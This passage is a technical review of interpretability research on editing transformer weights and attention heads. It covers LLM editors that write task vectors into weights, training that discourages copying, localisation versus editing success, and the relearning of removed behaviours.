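Changing only a channel's value does not change where the head attends. Oskin got better results by also editing the query and key, which added a term to the head's attention scores and increased its attention to a chosen token. The term's strength had to be set to suit each head, because attention scores vary by orders of magnitude between heads. If the term was too weak, it had no effect, and if it was too strong, it overwhelmed the original scores. At intermediate strengths, the term and the original scores combined, and the head favoured recent occurrences of the chosen token.

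This made it possible to install a small in-context mechanism. An edited head attends to an earlier token and writes a random direction as a marker. Two layers later, an edited neuron reads the marker and promotes another token. Oskin tested 24 combinations of tokens. The promoted token had a median rank of 29 where the earlier token had occurred and 4,970 elsewhere. For 54% of the combinations, at least one setting brought the promoted token into the top ten while increasing loss by less than 10%.

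A weight edit can therefore make a model's answer depend on something earlier in the prompt. But the two edited components perform a new function, and no heads were already supplying a different answer to the same question. The experiment shows that an edit can overcome dilution, but not what would happen if an editor redirected one of several name movers in the same way.

### Writing in-context learning into the weights

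Weight-space programming is a much more successful approach that mostly leaves attention unchanged. A language model inspects another network's weights and edits them without gradient descent. Skianis and Likas (2026) used this method in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* to make models perform tasks that normally require examples in the prompt.

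They gave an editor model access to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters, and 16 examples of a task such as naming antonyms or capital cities. The editor could run the smaller model at most 50 times, and had to edit its weights so that it would perform the task with no examples. Nothing in the instructions mentioned in-context learning or task vectors. (A task vector is the change that examples cause in the residual stream at the end of the prompt, much like the function vectors described earlier.)

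The table gives average accuracy over six tasks. For the four editors, the averages include only finished runs. The last column shows results for test prompts that used "Q" and "A" as labels instead of "Input" and "Output".

| Method | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 0 | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as editor | 8,512 | 88.5% | 13.4% |
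| Claude Opus 5.5 as editor | 4.4 million | 90.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon as editor | 374,080 | 93.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra as editor | 545,664 | 92.6% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 22 million | 87.9% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 494 million | 86.5% | 56.0% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to chosen weight matrices. Without examples or edits, the model got 0.3% right, and its errors were usually copies of the input. With the original labels, the edited models matched both prompting and fine-tuning, with no statistically reliable differences after correction for multiple comparisons. The method also worked on Llama, Mistral and a newer Qwen model, where 29 of 30 runs finished.

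The comparison with fine-tuning overstates the editors' performance in two ways. Including unfinished runs lowers the average for Opus 5.5 to 80.5%, below fine-tuning. The editors also knew the tasks already, and in about half of the runs they entered their own examples. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, while four kinds of fine-tuning reached 86.5 to 88.2% on the same data. Fable 5.1 reached 79.5% on the one set of examples tested. So the editors' own knowledge accounts for part of their performance, but the edits work fairly well without it.

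### What the editors wrote

In 89 of the 138 runs that Skianis and Likas analysed, the editor's main strategy was to write the task vector into the weights. The simplest version takes over an MLP neuron that is almost always silent. In Qwen2.5, a neuron with input x adds

silu(g · x) · (u · x) · d

to the residual stream, where g and u are its reading weights, d is its output column, and silu is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. The editor chooses a direction k for which k · x is about 1 at the end of an "Input/Output" prompt and about 0 elsewhere. It sets g and u to αk, where α is a constant, and sets d to v / (α · silu(α)), where v is the task vector. At the end of the right kind of prompt, the neuron then adds

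silu(α) · α · v / (α · silu(α)) = v,

and on ordinary text it adds almost nothing.

This confines an inserted vector to the right prompts only roughly, because the neuron responds to the format of the prompt rather than the task. In the edits that worked this way, the median activation of the largest neurons was 6.1 for the targeted task, 4.0 for the five other tasks, and zero for ordinary text. This explains why most edits leave general language ability intact but fail when the labels change.

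Telling the editor, GPT-6 Astra, about more wordings helped only with those wordings. When it was told that the test would use four wordings, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings, its edits reached 21% accuracy, compared with 17 to 30% for fine-tuning and 80% for examples in the prompt. An ordinary in-context circuit generalizes to new wordings much better than any of these lasting changes.

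Skianis and Likas checked the editors' explanations by looking for the task-vector construction in the weights and applying only that part of the edit. This kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of 47 runs. In five others, the neuron was present but the accuracy came from other changes, so finding a readable mechanism in an edit does not prove that the edit depends on it.

### Whether the edits changed the circuit or bypassed it

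Most of these edits bypass the heads that read the examples and reuse the later parts of the circuit. The added neuron supplies the task vector that those heads would have written, so the heads are no longer needed. A few neurons cannot store a hundred capital cities, so other parts of the model must still use the task vector and a country's name to produce its capital.

On arithmetic, the edits often replaced more of the computation. After Gemini 4 Argon edited it, Llama-3.2-1B scored 100% on doubling numbers and on adding 7, compared with 83% and 81% with 16 examples in the prompt instead. The edits' changes to the residual stream had a cosine similarity of about zero with the changes that examples make, so the model apparently solved the task differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the editor taught the model to count the letters in a word by storing the length of every vocabulary token and using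 an attention head to add them up.

Adding a task vector does not always work either. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that installs the one-neuron version automatically. It reached 84% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, but 38% on translation into French and at most 1% on arithmetic. They also tried the rank-one weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived, averaged over the 16 example queries, which reached only 13%. They tuned only its layer and strength, so a better version may exist, but the result is consistent with the expectation that one fixed change cannot easily work for every query.

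These experiments show that redundant heads do not always prevent lasting changes to in-context behaviour. To make a model perform a task without examples, an editor can ignore the redundant heads and write the signal they would have produced into the model's weights. In the simplest cases, this requires editing a few thousand weights and does not affect the model's general language ability.

But these edits, like the earlier patches into prompts without examples, meet little resistance because they only have to overcome the model's tendency to copy the input.

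One test comes closer to retargeting. Skianis and Likas gave the edited models 16 examples of a different task in the same format, so that the examples called for one task and the added neuron for another. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 to 13 points, depending on the editor, so the models usually still followed the examples. Redundancy may have protected the original behaviour, with several heads that process the examples outweighing the neuron's signal. The neuron may also have been less active, because examples change the model's state at the end of the prompt. Skianis and Likas give that explanation for another result, in which adding one example of the edited task lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points. Their main analysis compares outputs and residual streams but does not measure redundancy among heads, so whether redundancy played a part remains unknown.

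### How reliable these edits are

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful warning, although it does not concern in-context circuits. GPT-6 Astra edited a model with 0.8 billion parameters to improve its mathematics, and three separate attempts raised accuracy by 29, 27 and 5 points. All three changed the same matrix, but the first changed about a thousand weights and the second about two million. Very different edits can therefore achieve similar gains, so a successful edit is weak evidence of which mechanism the model used before. In six of the study's 16 experiments, which covered seven benchmarks and two models, the editor found nothing reliable and kept the original weights.

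An edit can also improve a score without improving the ability behind it. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) edited a model to raise its score on differential equations, which measured how closely its answers matched reference texts. The score rose by 24 to 32% on one type of equation, but the model solved no more of the equations correctly. It had only learned to write its answers in the references' notation. Someone who retargets an in-context mechanism could make the same mistake by checking only the output on one kind of prompt.

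### Discouraging copying during pretraining

Editing a finished model requires finding every head that performs the task, but changing the training objective avoids this because it affects all heads at once. Şahin and colleagues used this approach, which they call Hapax, to train their model to copy less.

Their rule excludes a token from the loss if it has already followed the same previous token in the text. If "Harry Potter" appears twice, the second "Potter" is left out. At every position that still counts towards the loss, the next token differs from whatever followed the current token before, so an induction head that copies always predicts the wrong token. That may explain why most of the heads with the strongest induction attention ended up lowering the copied token's score.

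Induction heads were rarer in the Hapax model and developed gradually instead of suddenly. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads directed more than 80% of their attention to the right token at some point in training, compared with one head in the Hapax model. As a result, the Hapax model was worse at copying. When asked to pick the first of three listed items, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

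To check that this was not just the effect of training on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy and the ordinary model with 93.7%, but the Hapax model reached only 13.3%.

Average accuracy on abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, held up, and both models learned these tasks at about the same point in training. The simplest explanation, which doesn't require redundancy, is that these tasks rely on function-vector heads, which still formed, and never relied much on copying heads.

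A stricter version of the rule also excluded tokens that nearly match earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss, up from 31.7%, and cut the accuracy of random copying by 89%. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. This shows that a training rule can damage other abilities more when it suppresses one more completely, but not that abstractive tasks need copying, since some of the drop may come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

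Hapax weakens a mechanism without giving it a new target. It also requires training a model from scratch. Şahin and colleagues draw their main results from one run of each kind, although they made additional comparisons with two further runs and a larger model. They ablated the copying heads one at a time, which cannot show whether the remaining heads back each other up.

### Whether localisation predicts where edits work

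Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the part of a model that holds a piece of information is the best place to edit it. They studied facts stored in GPT-J, such as the city where a landmark stands, and located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Then they replaced the fact with a rank-one edit to the MLP weights of one layer and compared the edit's results with those of the tracing.

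Across 652 facts, the layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

These percentages need careful interpretation because there was little variation to explain. The edits achieved at least 96% of the largest possible improvement in every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits in that one layer. Still, edits worked almost perfectly in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, so editing the fact did not require finding where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success.

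They then tried to make the editing task more like the tracing task. The edit had to make the model give the true answer when noise was added to the subject, which is what restoring an activation does. Tracing results now predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) repeated the comparison in small models trained entirely on invented facts. Because they wrote the training data, they could check exactly what each edit changed. Activation patching pointed to the first of the six layers, which was also the best place for a rank-one edit. But fine-tuning worked better on the last layers, because changing them did less damage to other facts. The best layer to edit therefore depends on the editing method as well as on where the information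 is.

Iofinova and Alistarh also tested models that learn the same information in two forms. For every subject in the training data, the first property completely determined the second. When they changed the first property of a single subject with a rank-one edit, the edit always succeeded, but the second property changed to match only 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first property for every subject, the model kept nearly all of its knowledge of the second. An edit can thus succeed on the test prompt and leave a second copy of the information intact, much as redirecting one head leaves the others working. However, the study edited stored facts and did not compare heads.

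Neither study tests whether locating an attention head predicts how well one can edit it. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of edit. The edits in the study by Skianis and Likas did not require locating the heads that read the examples, because they added a signal that made those heads unnecessary. Localisation should matter much more for retargeting, which has to reach every copy of the mechanism.

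### Whether a removed behaviour returns

Developers often continue to train a model after editing it, and training can undo the edit.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers took models fine-tuned to label names in text, pruned the neurons that mattered most for a concept, and retrained the models on the same task. Performance recovered within a few passes through the training data. The neurons that took over seem to have represented similar concepts before the pruning, which may have prepared them for the role.

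That resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which already attend to the right name before anyone removes the name movers. But redundancy is only a possible explanation, since similar neurons may not have served the same function beforehand. The retraining also directly rewarded the model for recovering what it had lost, so the result shows that removal is easy to reverse under those conditions, but not whether unrelated training would reverse it.

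The Hapax model offers some indirect evidence about attention heads. It copied random sequences about a seventh as accurately as the ordinary model after 5,000 steps, and about a third as accurately by the end of training, after 19,900 steps. Some copying ability therefore developed even though the objective never rewarded it.

Şahin and colleagues found a likely reason. They patched the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model into the untrained version of the same model. Some heads in later layers immediately attended slightly more to the tokens that an induction head would copy, and the highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training. Previous-token heads develop even when copying is discouraged, because they are useful for other purposes, such as combining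 word fragments, and some later heads tend to use their output.

An editor who redirected every induction head in a model would have reason to expect new ones to form with further training. Nearly a third of the tokens in the Hapax training data could be predicted by copying, so training on ordinary text strongly favours relearning how to copy. The model would also have heads available to learn it. In the image-labelling model that Singh and colleagues studied, each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task when the other seven were switched off.

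None of these studies finds all the heads that do one in-context task and permanently redirects them to another. Skianis and Likas come closest in one respect, because their LoRA fine-tuning changed the queries and values in every layer and so reached any redundant heads without having to identify them. But they trained the model on prompts without examples, where those heads had no competing task to carry out.
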